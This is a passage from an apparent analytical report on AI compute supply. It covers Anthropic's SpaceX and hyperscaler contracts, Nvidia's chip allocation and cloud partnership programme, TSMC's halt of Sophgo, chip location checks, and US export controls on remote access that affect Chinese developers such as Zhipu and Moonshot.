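Musk has written publicly that the lease might be renewed at a lower price, the same price or a higher one, or might end. Anthropic has the same right as SpaceX to end the lease, and if chips became plentiful it could threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowered the fee. Microsoft, for example, left its supplier Nscale in October 2026. Anthropic has also told investors that it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX machines first.

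SpaceX would also lose a large share of its revenue if it carried out the threat. Its revenue in the third quarter was $14.6 billion, including $5.0 billion from the customer reported to be Anthropic. If Anthropic paid $9.3 billion a quarter and SpaceX's other revenue stayed at about $9.5 billion, Anthropic would supply about half of the total. That makes it harder to accept SpaceX's argument in June that it did not depend on the contract.

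The argument about redeployment is stronger, though the scale has changed since SpaceX made it. According to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026), Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for compute, and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, has agreed to pay $150 million. Together, these payments equal about a third of what Anthropic will owe each month. To replace Anthropic, SpaceX would need several new customers of that size, or it would have to use the machines itself. The premium that Anthropic pays for short-term compute suggests that other buyers exist, at least while the shortage lasts.

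Which company has more leverage in a dispute therefore depends heavily on when it happens. In the spring of 2027 SpaceX would probably have more, because most of Anthropic's long-term capacity will not have arrived. A year later Anthropic may have more. Musk has claimed that lenders have almost stopped financing companies that rely on AI data centres alone. If he is right, some of the projects meant to replace SpaceX's machines will be delayed, and Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer.

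### What is public about the other large contracts

Anthropic's contract with Amazon is the clearest of its three hyperscaler deals. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon invested $5 billion at the same time and may invest up to $20 billion more. The $110.0 billion minimum in the S-1 is consistent with that announcement.

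Anthropic buys cloud services directly from Google, with a $121.3 billion minimum, and also leases Google-designed chips that another company has bought. That company has borrowed about $35 billion, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. Because of that guarantee, the lenders would have little reason to keep the chips running for a customer in default.

Microsoft's contract with Anthropic began as a $30 billion commitment in November 2025, and the minimum had grown to $44.9 billion a year later. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside the original commitment.

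The published amounts and lengths of these three deals do not show when a supplier could leave. Newspapers could accurately describe the SpaceX deal as worth $45 billion over three years, even though either side was free to end it within six months. Cape Fear Advisors writes that the SpaceX deal is the only one Anthropic names that either party can end on 90 days' notice, which suggests that the hyperscaler contracts are firmer. Even if they are, Anthropic would still have to follow its suppliers' rules on acceptable use.

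OpenAI has not published an S-1, so its commitments are known mainly from announcements and press reports. In October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute. The following month, Amazon signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI had reached about $22.4 billion by September 2025, and newspapers reported a deal with Oracle worth $300 billion over about five years.

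OpenAI made these deals after its spending had become concentrated on Microsoft. About half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors summarises. Ending the right of first refusal made it easier for OpenAI to spread its work across suppliers, but a new supplier has to build much of the capacity before OpenAI can use it.

### Why the published totals for Anthropic differ

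Between April and November 2026, news reports put Anthropic's compute commitments at anywhere from $100 billion to $900 billion. The figures differ mostly because they include different things.

| Published total | When | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $100 billion | April | Amazon alone, over ten years | Axios |
| At least $518 billion | September | Planned spending on AI infrastructure over ten years, from the draft filing | IT之家 |
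| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| Up to $750 billion | October | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Commitments of every kind | Cape Fear Advisors |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, running to 2045 | EconoTimes |

At least $389.9 billion of the $475 billion goes to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. The remaining $85 billion or so matches the up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took from the draft. Chip leases account for much of the increase to $750 billion, including more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips through Broadcom. Parekh's breakdown of the draft also includes up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation, so part of that total may not have been a commitment.

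The November figures are larger partly because they cover every kind of purchase and lease, and partly because Anthropic kept signing agreements. Between the draft and the first amendment, Google's minimum rose from $111 billion to $121.3 billion and Microsoft's from $31 billion to $44.9 billion.

Anthropic's firm commitments appear to be $681.6 billion, which is the $895.4 billion total minus $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable arrangements, but that figure may be too high. Payments to SpaceX after the contract becomes terminable would come to more than $12 billion between June and September 2027, yet the conditional category includes only $4.3 billion for the whole year to September. So Anthropic either counted those payments as firm or left them out of the total.

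Only about half of the $900.9 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. The $70.7 billion is a better guide to how much Anthropic depends on its suppliers now, because most of the full total is for data centres and chips that are not yet in use.

### When the supplier is also a shareholder and a competitor

Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion in April, according to Fortune (2026), based on a $380 billion valuation of the company. Anthropic's valuation later reached $965 billion. The higher the valuation, the more Amazon would lose by cutting off Anthropic's compute.

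Amazon's stake gives it much less control than the stake's size suggests. Anthropic's S-1 describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries almost no voting rights. A company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses a majority of the board. Because a supplier could not outvote the founders, it would have to use the compute contract or its role as a lender to change Anthropic's behaviour.

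Amazon lends to Anthropic on unusual terms. Its filings describe a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. If Amazon delivered late, Anthropic could be short of both compute and credit. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic (2026) expected its shares to begin trading on 19 November 2026, which would put the expiry in May 2029.

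AMD has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, under which it would invest up to $5 billion in the company and supply up to two gigawatts of capacity. Such investments help a developer pay for compute and give the supplier a reason to want it to succeed. But if the developer gets into financial trouble, the supplier can lose money on both unpaid bills and its shares in the developer. The contracts do not settle whether the supplier would then extend more credit to protect its investment or cut its losses early.

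Competition, however, gives suppliers a reason to take compute back, and among Anthropic's suppliers SpaceX has the most direct conflict. Its S-1 described Colossus II as the site where it was training Grok 5, its own next model, and also listed Colossus II among the sites that serve Anthropic, in the passage Willison quotes. Musk has said that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very tight. From spring 2027, it could take them without having to show that Anthropic had done anything wrong.

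## Can a chip maker refuse to supply an AI developer?

A chip maker can usually refuse a new order, and during a shortage it can do so in effect by offering a delivery date two years away. But the largest developers get most of their chips through cloud companies, so Nvidia affects them mainly by deciding which cloud companies get chips, when, and on what conditions. Nvidia's quarterly report of August 2026 attributes a meaningful amount of revenue to one "AI research and deployment company" that buys cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia does not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

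### How chip makers share out scarce chips

Chip allocation is a chip maker's decision about which customers get scarce chips, and when. Nvidia's direct buyers are mostly server manufacturers, distributors and cloud companies, with a few AI developers. They normally pay shortly after delivery, but some pay in advance. Nvidia received $15.6 billion in customer advances in the six months to late July 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Customers with strong credit ratings and very large orders can get up to a year to pay. Nvidia does not publish how much priority it gives customers who pay in advance.

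Nvidia's own suppliers limit how many chips it can deliver. TSMC makes the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Nvidia reserves both years ahead. Gerut (2026) reported in February that its supply commitments had risen from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in a single quarter. They stood at $279 billion in July, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said the July increase was mainly for memory, in remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research. By late October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

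Nearly all of the $279 billion falls due by January 2029. Unless memory makers expand production, the memory Nvidia has reserved until then leaves less for AMD and Google, so Nvidia's orders may also limit how many chips its rivals can sell.

By November 2026 the first systems built on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest design, were going to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, a neocloud. A developer that rents from any other provider has to wait, even if Nvidia has nothing against it. Nvidia can also change the order in which it supplies buyers who have no multi-year contract naming quantities. SiliconANGLE advises business buyers to sign such contracts and to agree in advance on an older chip as a fallback.

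### What the law requires of a seller that favours some buyers

A chip maker that has accepted an order for a fixed quantity and date breaches the contract if it fails to deliver. The buyer can buy substitutes and claim the extra cost, unless the contract limits damages. In a shortage, there may be no substitutes to buy.

The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, has a rule for sellers whose supply unexpectedly fails, for instance because of an embargo or a factory closure. The seller may divide what it has among its customers in any way that is "fair and reasonable", and may include regular customers who have no current contract. The rule does not excuse a seller that simply accepted more orders than it could fill.

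Competition law matters more to a developer that has no contract. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the US Supreme Court held that a company may generally choose its own customers. The main exceptions cover a monopolist that refuses to deal to protect its monopoly, competitors that agree to boycott someone, and sellers that make buyers promise not to use a rival's goods. Nvidia could therefore probably drop a developer whose politics it disliked, but it would run a much greater legal risk if it punished a cloud company for buying AMD chips.

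European law is stricter with dominant companies. In *United Brands* (1978) the Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier may not stop supplying a long-standing customer whose orders are normal. A new customer has a harder case, because it must usually show that it cannot do business without the product.

Competition regulators in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea have all asked Nvidia how it allocates supply. China's regulator has gone furthest. In September 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker chips, which broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia replied that US export controls had forced it to offer those chips.

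None of these rules works quickly. A competition case can take years, and a developer that missed one generation of chips would fall behind long before it won.

### Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership

On 1 July 2026 Nvidia announced a programme for neoclouds that wanted its chips but could not borrow enough to buy them. Nvidia promises to rent any capacity a neocloud fails to sell, which makes lenders more willing to finance the purchase. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the neocloud's revenue on top of the price of the chips (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*).

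If a cloud company installed 10,000 chips under the programme and rented 7,000 to start-ups, Nvidia would have to pay for the other 3,000. If the cloud company later found customers willing to pay more for those, it could take them back from Nvidia, reducing Nvidia's obligation accordingly.

Nvidia had committed $36 billion under these agreements by 26 July, typically over six years, with no payments due until its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. The first partners Nvidia announced were Sharon AI, with up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus, which is building a campus for up to 170,000 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Nvidia's share of the revenue is less certain. PYMNTS relayed a report that it could be 50% above a set threshold, but The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) states that Nvidia has never disclosed the percentages.

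The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 August that Nvidia had paused some of the deals the week before. Its unnamed sources said Nvidia had told some cloud companies to rent the chips only to customers Nvidia approved. According to Sophia's summary of the report for Reuters, Nvidia had also signalled that it would rather see the capacity spread among several smaller AI firms than go to one large customer. Some potential partners objected to this much control.

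Nvidia employees had told customers that the programme might attract antitrust scrutiny, according to the Journal. They were concerned about how far a company that sells chips to clouds may dictate how those clouds do business. Nvidia has an ordinary commercial reason to vet tenants, since it pays if they leave. But the same veto would let it keep chips from a developer it had never dealt with, and it could favour small firms that are unlikely to design their own chips. Gardizy's *Why Nvidia Aids Cloud Rivals of AWS, Google and Microsoft* describes a similar motive for Nvidia's earlier support of smaller clouds, while its largest customers were developing their own chips.

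Nvidia denied the pause the next day. Its spokesperson said the model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* points out that the Journal had reported only that some deals were on hold, not that the programme had ended, so the statement and the report can both be true. Nvidia's statement did not address the claim about approved customers.

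By the end of October the commitments had fallen to $32 billion, according to DoNews' *英伟达：与新云协议相关的承诺总额为320亿美元*, which adds that they take effect only if the cloud companies raise more money. The fall could be due to cancelled deals or to cloud companies finding their own tenants. No regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme by late August.

A November report in the *Financial Times* makes the Journal's account more plausible. According to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026), Nvidia was telling data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia was responding to pressure from Washington in this case, so its motive was different, but in both cases it reportedly told cloud companies whom they could serve.

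Nvidia's influence is greatest over companies that need its credit. Hyperscalers do not need it and buy on ordinary terms, but OpenAI now relies on it for a very large campus in Ohio. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the campus's lease and power payments, with the first phase due in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases. Nvidia could take over the lease only if OpenAI failed to pay, and it would then control the building as well as the supply of chips.

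### TSMC and Sophgo

TSMC stopped supplying a customer in October 2024 over a suspected link to Huawei, a Chinese company that US rules bar from using TSMC. The research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC matched it to one it had manufactured for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-equipment maker Bitmain. It suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments.

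Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a report to prove it, but this did not restore its supply. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers generally. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled items. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more.

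The threat of penalties explains why a manufacturer would cut off a customer before any wrongdoing was proved. Wrongly cutting off Sophgo would lose TSMC one modest customer, while wrongly continuing to supply it risked a huge fine and TSMC's standing with the US government. A supplier would be more reluctant to cut off a large American developer because the lost sales would be enormous, but a small developer accused of passing chips to a forbidden buyer could expect much the same treatment as Sophgo.

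The halt did not stop Huawei from using the chips that TSMC had already delivered. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of them.

### Could a chip maker disable chips it has already sold?

Nvidia says its chips have no built-in switch that could shut them down remotely. China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July 2025 to explain whether the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, had hidden weaknesses that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Five days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that hackers could use a built-in switch if they discovered it. Nvidia repeated the denial in its August 2026 quarterly report.

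Nvidia has an obvious interest in denying that its chips have a remote off switch, but nobody has publicly shown that one exists. Such a switch would also be hard to rely on, because the chip would have to receive the command and the data centre's owner can block outside connections. The cloud company that runs the machines can stop them far more easily.

A chip maker could still make installed chips less useful by refusing repairs, spare parts and software updates. Hardware faults are routine in large training runs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Most needed only a restart, so a developer without support from Nvidia would probably lose capacity gradually.

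The US Congress has considered a bill under which advanced chips would need some way of verifying their location before they could be exported, and exporters would have to report diverted chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it as the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. No such requirement had become law by late August 2026, when Nvidia still listed mandatory tracking among the conditions the government might impose. In early December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. A location requirement could become law as part of such a bill.

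A location check can work by timing a reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, and the check no longer rules out mainland China.

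The method can't show exactly where a chip is, and slow networks can make an honest owner look suspicious. Someone who extracted the secret key could answer from elsewhere. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, leaving only the missing reply as a warning. The location also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a customer in Beijing can rent a machine in Malaysia over the internet. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips, including their location, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

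A location check alone has little effect on a developer that uses machines in approved places, but it would matter far more if a law linked it to a shutdown mechanism. Nvidia has warned investors that the US government might require features that could "disable or impair" chips after unauthorised use, configuration or movement. Whoever controlled such a feature could stop a developer's machines at several cloud companies at once, regardless of the developer's contracts with them.

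### How far other chips reduce Nvidia's hold

Some developers can already do without much of Nvidia's supply because they use Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) or Amazon's Trainium chips. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses Amazon's Indiana campus, which runs on Trainium. If Nvidia cut off every cloud that serves Anthropic, Anthropic would lose planned expansion and some flexibility, but it could keep training and serving models.

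Tom's Hardware has described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as still deeply dependent on Nvidia for the most advanced AI work. This is fair for their cloud businesses, where many customers want Nvidia chips because their software runs on them, but it is a poor description of Google's own models.

OpenAI has more to lose, because its main cloud suppliers built their AI data centres largely around Nvidia chips. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy up to six gigawatts of AMD chips, and it is designing its own chip with Broadcom. Both alternatives take years to arrive in quantity, and developers have to adapt their software to them.

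Nvidia publishes some AI models and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but it earns its money by selling chips across the industry. A developer that moved entirely from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs would replace a fairly neutral supplier with a direct competitor.

Most of these chips still come from TSMC, and they compete for the same memory. Microsoft has arranged for Intel to make some of its Maia chips, but neither Intel nor Samsung can currently replace TSMC's output of advanced AI processors. A developer can protect itself against a dispute with Nvidia by using several kinds of chip, but an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would delay new supplies of nearly all of them.

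A foundry can more easily refuse an AI developer that designs its own chips. TSMC has no practical way to refuse Anthropic alone, because TSMC's customers decide where the finished chips go. But it could refuse to make a chip that OpenAI had designed, just as it stopped making Sophgo's. TSMC has no commercial reason to do so, though a government that wanted to stop the project would know to contact TSMC.

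## How do export controls deny developers chips and rented computers?

The Taiwanese company TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company, because it feared breaking American law. US export controls require sellers to get an export licence from the government before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. China has been the main target of its AI chip rules since October 2022, so Chinese developers' experience is the best evidence of what happens when a government withholds compute.

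### Which chips and buyers need a licence

BIS sorts AI chips mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion calculations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. Data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more are in the most tightly controlled class, and the controls also cover servers that contain them.

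The first version of the rule, in October 2022, also depended on how fast chips could exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered those chips by dropping the link test. It also added a test of performance relative to chip size, to cover small chips that buyers could combine. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 kept it outside the new limits.

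The seller has to apply for the licence, and whether it needs one depends on where the chips are going and where the buyer has its headquarters. The 2023 rules cover China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, they also cover any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places, so a Beijing company cannot avoid them by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore. For these buyers BIS began from a presumption of denial, meaning it refused a licence unless the seller gave it a strong reason not to.

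### Why the rules cover chips made in Taiwan

US law also covers some foreign products that depend on American technology, under foreign direct product rules. A seller needs a licence for an item, even one that has never been in the United States, if it meets two conditions. The first concerns how the item was made, for instance whether the factory used certain American software or machines. The second concerns where the item is going or who will receive it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes one of these rules, which applies only to certain companies on the Entity List. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, so the first condition excludes very few AI chips.

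A Chinese developer can't escape the controls by designing its own chip and sending the design to TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires foundries and chip packagers to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example by certifying that it has too few transistors to be one. A November 2026 rule removed some ways of rebutting this presumption for designers in countries subject to licence requirements.

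### What the Entity List cost Zhipu

The Entity List names organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

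On 16 January 2025 the committee added ten companies belonging to Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas. Its stated reason was one sentence accusing them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). The listing took effect on publication, but goods already on their way had until 18 February to arrive.

Because Zhipu had its headquarters in China, its suppliers already needed a licence to sell it advanced chips. The listing extended that requirement to everything covered by US export rules, including ordinary servers, software and weaker chips, again with a presumption of denial. Zhipu could therefore lose access to chips such as the H20, which other Chinese companies could still buy without a licence at the time.

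After the listing, Zhipu could still use the chips it had, buy Chinese ones and rent computers from other companies. Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist* quotes Zhipu's response that it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business. Zhipu had reason to reassure its customers whatever the effect, but its later releases make the statement fairly credible.

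Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, or weights, in July 2025. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which worked on Zhipu's share listing, ranked it third in the world across twelve standard tests. GLM-4.6 followed in September and GLM-5 in early 2026. In its results for 2025, Zhipu claimed that its models had consistently ranked first in the world among open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026 it released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips.

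Zhipu could also still raise money. It sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) reported that the company was seeking about six times as much in July. It offered some of the July shares to large American investors, since the Entity List restricts what companies may send to Zhipu but not who may own it. Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724 million yuan, but it lost more than four times that amount, according to Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* (2026).

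In early 2026 Zhipu rationed new subscriptions to its coding service because it still had too few machines to meet demand. American developers have also limited their customers' use, so the listing may explain only part of the shortage.

### Why renting chips abroad was allowed

A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia chips could rent them in another country. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia bought 5,000 H100s. The seller needed no licence, because the rules restricted neither Malaysia nor the buyer. A developer in Beijing could then send its code and data to Malaysia over the internet, train a model there and copy the weights home without any chip entering China.

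In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not an export and fell outside its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received the results of calculations but no controlled hardware, software or technology. In May 2025 BIS warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a model would support weapons programmes or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training remained permitted.

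Chinese companies used this freedom on a large scale. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report, which it credits to *The New York Times*, that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

### What changed on 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. It took effect on 19 November, three days after the bureau made the text public. As an interim final rule, it applies while the government collects comments.

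"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. That is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. A rented cluster of that size would be more than two and a half times the limit.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work over a network count as one towards the threshold. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that bought chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export.

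The table shows how the rule treats some typical shipments of advanced chips. BIS now also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

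| Where the chips go | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre in China | Licence | Licence |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Norway | Licence | Licence |
| A Norwegian cloud company that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | No licence | Licence |
| A Norwegian cloud company that rents 100 H100s to a Chinese developer and has no other Chinese customers | No licence | No licence |
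| A Malaysian cloud company with only local customers | No licence | Licence |
| A US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so they could lose the right to buy more American chips. The US government cannot switch off a server in Johor, but it can threaten the chip supply that most cloud companies depend on.

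BIS will review applications case by case instead of presuming denial as it did in 2023, so some Chinese customers may keep their machines. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. This should help companies such as Alibaba, which have other large businesses, more than developers that only make models.

Some of the rule's legal claims may not survive a challenge. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about the status of earlier data centre deals "significant but contestable". If BIS treated past rentals as violations, operators who had relied on its opinions since 2009 would have a strong complaint. The drafting process was also unusual. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the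 National Security Council, the president's security staff. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a rule written that way.

The rule also affects developers outside China. A laboratory in Singapore or Brazil that wants its own cluster now needs US government approval for the chips, while an American cloud company operating nearby does not. The laboratory's easiest way to get compute may be to rent it from a hyperscaler.

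### What Moonshot and Zhipu expect

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted by The Business Times. The rule makes a total loss possible but not certain. Moonshot's staff know best how much computing power they rent, but they have a motive to make the restrictions look damaging.

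Releasing models less often could leave Moonshot further behind American developers. Suppose each new Moonshot model arrives four months behind the best American one and then stays the same while American models improve. If Moonshot released a model every six months, it would be seven months behind on average and ten at worst. If it released one every twelve months, it would be ten months behind on average and sixteen at worst. China's overall gap would grow less, because other Chinese developers would release models in between.

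Zhipu is also late. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to unnamed people quoted by The Business Times. One of them blamed the delay so far partly on American developers' better defences against distillation of their models. That delay began before the November rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused it. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

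Rental prices provide some evidence beyond what the companies say. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but rental prices also change when new machines come online.

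### Changes of policy in Washington

The November rule replaced the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. Companies were then unsure whether the older licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's summary of the guidance. The November rule repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, but the government had already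 used export powers against Anthropic's models in June.

Policy on individual chips has changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China, then promised in July to grant such licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose TPP is nearly seven times the H20's, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

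BIS put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026. Chips that score under 21,000 TPP and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The H200 qualifies, while Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, does not. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, the buyer must check the identity of remote users, and the sale must comply with the other controls on buyers and uses. The change therefore does not help companies on the Entity List, such as Zhipu.

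The Entity List has become part of trade bargaining, so a Chinese developer's supplies can depend on negotiations over rare earths. The list does not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, which is why the committee had to name Zhipu's ten companies one by one. In September 2025 BIS extended it to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Six weeks later BIS suspended the change until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its controls on rare earths in return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

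Members of Congress from both parties have pressed for controls that would be harder for a president to relax. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS explicit power over remote access to chips. In early December 2026, lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval for the chip controls proposed for the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

### China's own limits on Nvidia purchases

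Chinese developers also face pressure from their own government. While Washington was reopening sales of the H20, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in November 2025 that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

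The Chinese government gave security as a reason, and its regulator had already questioned Nvidia about hidden weaknesses in the H20. The government also wants customers for Huawei and other domestic chip makers. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small numbers of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

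A developer inside China may therefore need both governments' consent for the same chip. Renting chips abroad required neither government's consent, because the Chinese limits applied to chips that Chinese companies bought or installed at home. The November rule therefore harms these developers more than its text suggests, and those who lose overseas machines may have to rely on Chinese chips, which are in short supply.

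### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Estimates suggest that Chinese developers have kept pace with American ones despite the controls, though several months behind. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that the gap could reach nine months. That would be well within the earlier range, and it seems modest beside the "dire future" that The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described in the same month.

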